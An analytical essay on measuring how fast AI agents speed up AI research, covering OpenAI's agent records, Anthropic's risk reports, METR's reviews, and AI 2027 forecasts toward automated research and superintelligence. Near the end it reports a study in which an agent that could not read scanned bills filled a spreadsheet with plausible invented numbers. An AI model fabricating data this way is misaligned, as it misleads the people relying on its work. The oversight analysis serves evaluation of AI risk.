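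Running time has similar problems. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 24.8 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. By the November report, average running time had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Four agents can spend an afternoon on the same problem, and the researcher may use only one of the results.

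Grendel1209 (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reads the November charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform* as showing that researchers' use of coding tools and tokens rose by about 900% after July, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly leveled out. In September, OpenAI had reported that experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since it began counting in January 2025, but noted that its supply of computing power had also grown. More agent output doesn't necessarily mean more experiments, especially if there isn't enough computing power to run them right away.

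A hypothetical researcher shows how far tokens can differ from hours. The hours include the time spent instructing agents and checking their work.

| Task | Agent tokens per day | Share of tokens | Researcher's hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200,000 | 60% | 2 | 25% |
| Monitoring runs | 130,000 | 39% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Deciding | 4,000 | 1% | 5 | 62.5% |

Deciding takes up most of the day in this job, but an analyst who saw only the tokens would conclude that it was a trivial part of the work. The researcher may decide in meetings, on a whiteboard or while walking home, and a coding agent records none of this. The outcome may be a single sentence, such as an instruction to cancel a run.

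The tiny share for planning and decisions in OpenAI's records has several possible explanations. Decisions might take little of researchers' time, as the 2024 interviews with AI researchers suggest about planning. They might take a lot of time but few words. Researchers might also keep decisions for themselves because agents make them badly, or because researchers have to answer to managers for them. The interviews in the November report at least partly support the idea that agents make decisions badly. The Rundown AI says that interviewees criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

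### Delegated work compared with benchmark tasks

If each kind of work were weighted by its share of tokens, the six AI research benchmarks rated earlier would look fairly representative. Code and runs make up 61% of the tokens in the table, and all six benchmarks test some of both. None tests decisions between projects, which account for only 0.7% of the tokens. A benchmark developer could cite these figures to argue that leaving out such decisions does almost no harm.

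That argument would be circular. Developers build benchmarks from work that is easy to specify and check, and researchers have good reason to delegate the same kind of work, since it takes them little time to describe and review. Both samples therefore leave out much of the work that is hard to specify or check, so their agreement is weak evidence that benchmarks represent AI research as a whole.

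The records are better evidence of what benchmarks should add. If agents already do a lot of one kind of work at OpenAI, that work is part of AI research, whatever its exact weight. The clearest example is technical help and review, which accounts for 29% of the tokens. None of the six benchmarks scores an agent on answering a colleague's question or reviewing someone else's code. Even if half of those tokens belong in more specific categories, the other half would still be twice as many as agents output for analyzing experiments, which two of the six benchmarks partly test.

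The records also show where a benchmark's working conditions may matter. All six benchmarks test monitoring only on small jobs, and OpenAI's 79% figure for monitoring doesn't show how agents do on its largest runs. For inference and serving, both the records and the benchmark evidence suggest that agents have trouble. At OpenAI they succeeded without help only a quarter of the time, and on InferenceBench a random search for better settings beat every agent. OpenAI's tasks probably involve existing systems that other teams rely on, while InferenceBench starts from nothing on one chip. Agents' trouble in both settings is useful evidence that the weakness isn't just a result of how the benchmark is set up.

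### Data that would give real task weights

OpenAI could get much better weights by asking its researchers at random moments what they are doing. If the 101 people who took the survey for the November report answered four times a day for a week, OpenAI would have about 2,000 observations. For a task that takes up 4% of working time, the margin of error would be a little under one percentage point if the answers were independent, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be alike. That would be enough to tell whether decisions take up 4% of the week or 20%.

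According to EconoTimes, the median researcher in the survey would hypothetically give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. The Rundown AI gives the period of this hypothetical trade as three months. These answers suggest that researchers value the agents highly, but they don't show why. A researcher might give up 40% of their colleagues because agents do 40% of the work, or because agents remove one particularly annoying delay.

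Hours alone wouldn't show how well agents can do the work that researchers keep for themselves. To measure that, OpenAI could draw tasks at random from researchers' plans and have an agent attempt each one, whether or not the researcher would have delegated it. Comparing the results with those for ordinary delegated tasks would show how much researchers raise the success rate by choosing which tasks to delegate. If OpenAI gave the same set of tasks to each new model, it could also tell how much of any rise in the success rate came from better agents rather than better delegation. It would need to replace the tasks as their solutions entered training data.

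Someone would also have to time people doing some of the tasks to check the estimates of human time. Experts could grade a sample of the cases that OpenAI left out as uncertain. This would be expensive for long tasks, but a few dozen might be enough to reveal a large bias.

OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up the development of later AI systems. Hours by category would be a sensible addition and would probably reveal less about a company's methods than descriptions of its experiments would. Companies would also need to record where important ideas come from, because neither hours nor tokens measure an idea's value. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex helped produce key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Those insights may account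 for very few of the tokens in OpenAI's records.

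## Anthropic's evidence on research speed and METR's reviews of it

OpenAI's records describe the work that researchers hand to agents, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has relied on other evidence. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of automated research, so it surveyed its staff. It later gave more weight to how fast its models were improving. METR reviewed both kinds of evidence.

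### A suite that models had outgrown

Anthropic tests its models on an internal suite of AI research tasks, most of which it keeps private. One task is kernel optimization, or speeding up the small programs that do the calculations on an AI chip. SmarterX, a site that covers AI for businesses, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup. Anthropic's threshold was 300-fold, which it took to represent 40 hours of human work.

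Once a model passes a threshold like this, the test provides little more information about its ability. The model might be able to replace 40 hours of expert work or 400. The task was also narrow. Like the problems in InferenceBench, it falls under "Build" on Epoch AI's list and gives the agent one number to improve.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Saturation remained a problem with later models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in its August report, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests were saturated.

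### The staff survey

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months, become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Respondents were to assume only modest improvements to the model's tools and the software around it.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But five had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted them and later said that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

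The same employees said AI had made them between 30% and 700% more productive. SmarterX gives the average as 152%, or about two and a half times as much work. With only 16 answers, the average depends heavily on the highest one. If one person reported 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%. Staff also said the model could work alone for days but couldn't manage a week-long task by itself.

These answers are compatible. A drop-in replacement has to do everything an entry-level researcher does, so an agent that lacks even one skill gets a "no". An agent that could do nine-tenths of the job would get the same answer as one that could do a tenth.

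### METR's criticisms in May

In its May 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey was poor evidence for this. Its most serious complaint about the questions was that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who considered a replacement almost impossible would have given the same answer as someone who gave it a 45% chance. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

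The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its first line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

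METR considered the small sample a minor issue. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 respondents at random and all of them had said no, up to about 17% of its researchers could still have disagreed (at 95% confidence). A larger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't make people better at judging AI's effect on their work. METR doubted that they could judge it accurately, partly because of its own trial with programmers.

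METR also pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing researchers altogether, which any test of full automation would miss. For example, people might still choose the overall direction while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results. Respondents would still answer "no" to the survey question, even though AI would have taken over most of the six categories on Epoch AI's list.

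Anthropic accepted at least one correction from METR. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR wrote a second version of its review on the understanding that Anthropic would fix the count. Anthropic also gave METR examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and an analysis of how its staff used the model, which METR accepted as further evidence of lower risk.

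Even so, METR said that, based on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a major field of research. It recommended that Anthropic also report earlier signs of faster progress, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of computing power produces).

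### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next assessment measured progress much more directly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models.

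METR's review lasted from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

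METR concluded in a review published on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared the slope of the index before and after October 2025. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration would be a factor of 1.9.

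| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also plausible |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable methods | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. An earlier estimate was about 1.7, and Mowshowitz attributes the rise since then to the addition of recent internal models, which outsiders can't test. He thinks the results from public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump with no lasting change in pace.

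The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, since even the lowest estimate is above 1. The evidence for a doubling is weaker, and much of it is secret. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, the kind of evidence METR had asked for in May, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

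METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

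Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor, by people or AI, and C is the computing power researchers use for experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 46%. Labor would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double progress without more computing power.

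Once Tadepalli counts the growth in computing power for experiments separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI with the effect of that growth too. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had good reason to give them more computing power for their additional experiments. If that was its only reason, AI indirectly caused this part of the acceleration as well. But a forecaster has to separate the two effects, because a company that runs short of chips will lose the acceleration from added computing power while AI continues to make its researchers faster.

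Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, uses similar reasoning to argue that a doubling of overall progress understates AI's effect on research. AI assistance doesn't supply more chips or data, and researchers find the easiest ideas first. So if AI help alone had doubled progress, it must have sped up the research itself much more than twofold. Tadepalli's adjustment weakens this conclusion, because the more additional computing power contributed to the doubling, the less AI needs to have contributed.

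### What "well-specified" leaves out

Unlike the AI research benchmarks rated earlier, a mathematics test in AECI doesn't have to resemble a researcher's job, because it measures the models that the research produces. If an engineer keeps a cluster running or a manager cancels a weak project, the next model may score higher, and the index captures some of the benefit without testing either task.

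The index still covers only part of what models can do. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes most AI benchmarks as collections of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. They leave out work with an unclear goal, work that depends on months of context, and work whose quality only an expert can judge. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions that had unclear goals and needed an expert to judge the quality of the work, and the agents did badly on both.

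Acceleration could be much smaller on that kind of work. Suppose models improve twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks and at the old pace on everything else. If the two kinds of work count equally, models improve 1.5 times as fast overall. METR is uncertain about the link between its estimate and broader real-world capability. Saturation is also a growing problem for AECI, as it was for the internal suite.

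### The August report and the November threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects a rate of improvement in overall capabilities that is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

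The public version of Anthropic's August report described a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was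 low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, it announced in an amended filing that it had met it. Anthropic said this judgment rested on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on anything it had seen current models do (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day before the amended filing, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

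Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research. An early warning should probably depend on expectations, because a company that waited for proof would have less time to prepare. But outsiders can check an expectation only if they can see the forecast behind it, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

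METR's doubling also can't be compared directly with the policy's threshold, because METR used the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If AI was already helping in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and its estimate is too low. If those months were unusually slow for other reasons, which METR says is possible, its estimate is too high. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

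### Measuring tasks and measuring output

A measure of the whole research process can detect changes that agent benchmarks miss, because most of these benchmarks don't count help that leaves a person in charge. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Even so, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast.

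The disadvantage of measuring output is that the same result can have different causes. Suppose a project used to take 50 hours of coding followed by 50 hours of planning and analysis. At one company, agents reduce the coding to almost nothing and leave the rest unchanged. At another, they halve both. Both companies now finish in about 50 hours, so their measured speed is the same. But if the next model doubles the speed of coding, the first company will save almost no time, while the second will save 12.5 hours.

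We would need figures for separate kinds of work to tell which company Anthropic resembles. METR's public assessment does not estimate acceleration for individual stages of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details of the possible bottlenecks are redacted.

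## What task coverage implies for forecasts of automated AI research

A bottleneck task limits the speed of a whole job because it hasn't sped up with the rest. If benchmarks leave out tasks that are bottlenecks in AI research, a forecast based on benchmark scores can overstate how much agents speed up research before full automation, and can put the date of full automation too early.

The invented job of 50% coding, 30% monitoring and 20% deciding shows how large the first error can be. Suppose AI makes coding 10 times as fast and monitoring twice as fast, and has no effect on deciding.

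### From faster tasks to a faster job

Assume that every project needs the three tasks in fixed proportions, such as 50 hours of coding, 30 of monitoring and 20 of deciding. With AI, they take 5, 15 and 20 hours. The project takes 40 hours instead of 100, so a researcher who puts the saved time into the next project works 2.5 times as fast. In general:

speedup = 1 / (s₁/g₁ + s₂/g₂ + s₃/g₃)

Each s is a task's original share of working time, and each g is that task's speedup. This relationship is Amdahl's law. If coding and monitoring became instantaneous, the 20 hours of deciding would remain, so the job could run at most 100/20 = 5 times as fast.

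The researcher gets these gains only by moving time from one task to another. If different people do the coding and the deciding, and nobody can switch, the deciders still spend as long on each project as before. Code piles up for projects that nobody has approved, and the team completes no more projects than it used to.

Fixed proportions may also be too strict, because one task can sometimes partly replace another. When code takes little time to write, a researcher can test three options instead of working out which is best. Economists often describe such cases with a Cobb-Douglas function, which Autor and colleagues used for routine and nonroutine labor. The function raises the amount of each task to the power of that task's share, then multiplies the results together. Researchers then get the most done by dividing their time as before, so the speedup is 10^0.5 × 2^0.3 × 1^0.2, or about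 3.9. The speedup has no upper limit, but making coding another ten times faster would multiply it by only 3.2.

Both results are special cases of a formula that Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses for two kinds of work. Extended to any number of tasks, it is:

speedup = (Σ s × g^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. The job runs 2.5 times as fast when σ is 0 and about 3.1 times as fast when σ is 0.5, and the speedup approaches 3.9 times as σ approaches 1.

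The table keeps the three task speedups the same and changes only the weights.

| Coding / monitoring / deciding | Fixed proportions | Cobb-Douglas | Limit with fixed proportions if deciding never speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% (the job) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 3.2 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 62.5% / 37.5% / 0% (deciding left out) | 4.0 | 5.5 | None |
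| 90% / 10% / 0% (the benchmark's mix) | 7.1 | 8.5 | None |

A forecaster who knew every task's speedup but used the benchmark's weights would expect the job to run 7.1 times as fast, when the correct figure is 2.5. Correcting the mix of coding and monitoring lowers the estimate to 4.0, and adding the missing task lowers it to 2.5. Omitting that task is the worse error because it hides a limit on the total speedup, so the forecaster would expect better coding agents to keep speeding up the job indefinitely.

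The weights also change as AI improves. After the 2.5-fold speedup of the 40-hour project, deciding takes half the remaining time and coding an eighth. Doubling the speed of coding again would raise the job's speedup from 2.5 to 2.7, while doubling the speed of deciding would raise it to 3.3. Coding benchmarks therefore become less informative about the job's speed as coding agents get better.

### AI 2027's allowance for the missing work

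AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI company automates its coding in March 2027 and builds a superintelligence by the end of that year. The forecasts behind it treat coding separately from the rest of research. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when a company will have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The coding tasks include implementing experiments but not having ideas or setting priorities.

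Their simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Task coverage affects their choice of the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put it at six months of working time on a company's real tasks, but at ten years on an extended version of METR's suite. The longer horizon allows for the gap between METR's tasks and real work, and for a company's best people being faster than those METR timed.

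Raising the required horizon from six months to ten years adds 4.3 doublings, which would delay the forecast by about 19 months if horizons kept doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough, which at the same rate would make the forecast 28 months earlier than Lifland's figure does. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. The full model also allows for faster doubling at longer horizons, which makes the requirement matter less, but the required horizon is still largely a guess about how far METR's tasks are from the job.

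The other method lists the gaps between a benchmark and the job. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when an agent would match the best people on five of RE-Bench's seven problems. They then estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each remaining gap. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the median estimates in months.

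| Gap | What the agent must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Vague goals and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The company's exact projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
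| Cost and speed | Working 30 times as fast in large numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Unknown difficulties | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

This approach treats coverage much more carefully than extending a line until it crosses a threshold, but most of the numbers come from intuition. Lifland estimated the feedback gap by guessing three ranges and having OpenAI's o3-mini combine them, which gave an interval from 0.8 to 45 months. Later evidence hasn't narrowed it much. On TasteVal, hiding the score about halved the efficiency of two Claude models, a loss equal to roughly three months of progress at the recent rate. That supports the low estimates, but only for small problems that people had already defined.

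The method also depends on a complete list of gaps. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at predicting which abilities a job needs, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The "anything else" row allows for this, but nobody can know whether 3 months or 15 is enough. FutureSearch was particularly concerned about planning and coordination. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* points out that even speeding up a single program requires someone to choose an approach, divide the work among agents and combine the results, so these decisions remain part of the work even if the definition of coding leaves them out. With this method, FutureSearch's median for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

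### From a superhuman coder to automated research

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates that superhuman coders would speed up coding about 100-fold but algorithmic progress only fivefold, because a company using them would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and choose what to do next.

For the fivefold estimate to hold, coding would have to take up about 81% of the original research process with fixed proportions, but only 35% with a Cobb-Douglas function. If coding's share were 50%, the two formulas would give multipliers of 2 and 10, respectively. A multiplier of 5 is therefore reasonable, but so are much lower and higher ones. Narrowing the range would require measuring how long each part of the process takes, including the waiting.

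The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers at their whole job and works much faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already qualify. If it doesn't, they think people working without AI would need about four years to add the missing skills. In their simulation, AI reduces the median wait to about four months, because its multiplier on research speed rises from 5 to 25 during that time. With a constant multiplier of 5, the wait would be about ten months, and with a multiplier of 2, two years. An error in the weight given to coding would therefore also change the forecast of how soon AI takes over the other tasks.

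*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* disputes these multipliers. By the median estimates, people working without AI would take well over a century to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. The scenario fits that work into less than a year by assuming multipliers that reach 250 and then 2,000. If the mix of activities in the research process stays fixed, a 250-fold speedup is impossible when any activity that makes up 0.4% of the process stays at its old speed.

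The forecasters replied in the discussion of the essay that their milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers now do to improve AI's research abilities. This answers part of the objection, because a system that still needed people for one task wouldn't count as a superhuman AI researcher. An overlooked human task would therefore delay the milestone instead of lowering the multiplier after it. But experiments would still take as long to run, and the milestone's date would depend on whichever task AI learns last.

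### How the forecasters revised their estimates

In May 2025, Lifland moved his median forecasts for a superhuman coder 15 to 18 months later, to February 2029 with one method and March 2030 with the other. Most of the change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. The forecasters later found a bug in how the original model handled partial automation. In one example, the model multiplied the pace of progress by 3.06 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug changed the median by about nine months.

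In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced these methods with a model that treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Its medians for full coding automation were three to five years later than the earlier model's, largely because it assumed that partial automation would speed up research less. The forecasters say these changes to the model affected their views more than the new evidence since April 2025 did.

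The new model also has a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then relied less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the required uplift is 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which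 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure in their full model, would delay the forecast date by less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift matters more. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, would delay the date by almost a year, while starting from 4, the average in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, would make it eight months earlier. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how well engineers can judge their own speed, though it no longer depends on the gap between METR's tasks and real coding.

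Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was more confident because uplift, revenue and time horizons gave almost the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the group concedes that they may have unconsciously favored values that fit their existing views. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered the estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. These forecasts assume that companies move as fast as the technology allows.

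### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its codebases in the second quarter of 2026 as contributors did between 2021 and 2024. To estimate how much faster this makes research, Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

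In the invented job, the choice of formula changed the answer from 2.5 to 3.9. The same choice barely changes Kwa's result, because he starts from the amount of code produced instead of the speed of coding, and the amount also reflects how researchers have rearranged their time.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
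|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If other work is a serious bottleneck (the first row), researchers move much of their time from coding to other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding has become extremely productive. If code is a good substitute for other work (the last row), they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup per hour explains the same output. The agreement is partly luck, because the two effects nearly cancel when output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4.

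The data don't fit a model in which projects need coding and other work in strictly fixed proportions. Under that model, researchers who once spent half their time on other work could finish only twice as many projects even if coding were instantaneous, so they would need only twice as much code. On Kwa's assumptions, an eightfold rise in code means that the rest of the job is not an absolute bottleneck.

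The result is much more sensitive to coding's original share of the job. With a 30% share the uplift would be 1.9, and with 70% it would be 4.3. Kwa uses 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very uncertain about it.

Other objections concern what the code is worth:

- AI may write more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI.
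- Researchers may write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.
- Coding with agents may be fun or easy to show a manager, so people may do more of it than the research needs.

Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting for the extra length of AI-written code as well lowers it to about 2. In reply to the objection about length, he notes that output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code. He settles on an uplift of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If AI-written code were 1.5 times as long and half of it were nearly worthless, the real increase in output would be 2.7-fold and the uplift only 1.6.

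The assumption about researchers' time is the hardest to defend. Kwa infers that the extra code is useful because sensible researchers wouldn't spend time on useless code. But someone who believes that decisions are a strict bottleneck could conclude from the same data that much of the code is wasted. The code count makes a substantial uplift likely, but whether the uplift is above 2 depends on how people spend their time and what the code is for.

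### Whether missing tasks will delay automation

If the last work AI learns is the hard-to-score work that benchmarks leave out, a trend in benchmark scores will predict full automation too early. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI could do most research tasks while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still held back progress.

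They add that automating this last activity could then speed up progress dramatically. A bottleneck therefore delays the acceleration but can also make it more abrupt. In the invented job with fixed proportions, the work goes five times as fast once coding and monitoring are instantaneous. If AI then doubles the speed of deciding, the work goes ten times as fast, although deciding was only a fifth of the original job.

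One argument against long delays is that AI might reach the same results another way. A company might skip some human tasks, or avoid difficult judgments by having AI do more of the easier work. For example, agents could run five experiments at once instead of taking a day to choose the best one. If such changes removed half of the decision-making in the invented job, its speedup would rise from 2.5 to 3.3 times.

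In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared recordings of 48 people and four agents doing 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Software grouped each recording into steps and matched the steps between workers. People and agents shared 83% of the steps, almost always in the same order. But the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people used a variety of visual tools.

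On tasks that both agents and people completed, the agents took 88% less time, but their success rates were much lower, and some made up data. One agent that couldn't read a set of scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers. The success rates are out of date, but the similarity between the steps agents and people took suggests that a list of human tasks is still a reasonable starting point. Testing whether an agent can use the same tools as a person would be less useful. However, people designed and specified these tasks, so the study can't show how agents would organize a research program of their own.

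People who delegated a single step to AI worked about 24% faster than people who used no AI. Those who delegated the whole task worked about 18% slower, largely because they had to check and repair the results, though they may also have been less skilled. Work done by better agents will need less repair, but forecasts should still allow time for checking it.

Forecasters' past mistakes are another reason to doubt long delays. The AI Futures Project cites Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks. The model estimated how much computing power and algorithms would have to improve to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. It originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with the newer data the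 model predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Faster growth in computing power and better algorithms are weak evidence of whether AI can do tasks that are hard to score. Revenue is better evidence, because customers pay for help with their real work. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, although Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead expect the growth to slow soon. They also find that progress has run at only 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, so that scenario was too fast, whereas the Full Takeoff Model was too slow. It would therefore be wrong to shorten every forecast just because some have been too slow.

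### Computing power as a separate limit

Even if agents could do every task, experiments would still need chips. Kwa models the speed of progress as L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is labor and C is computing power, a formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic. With no additional chips, a labor uplift of 2.8 speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.8, so Kwa's estimate could be compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's progress.

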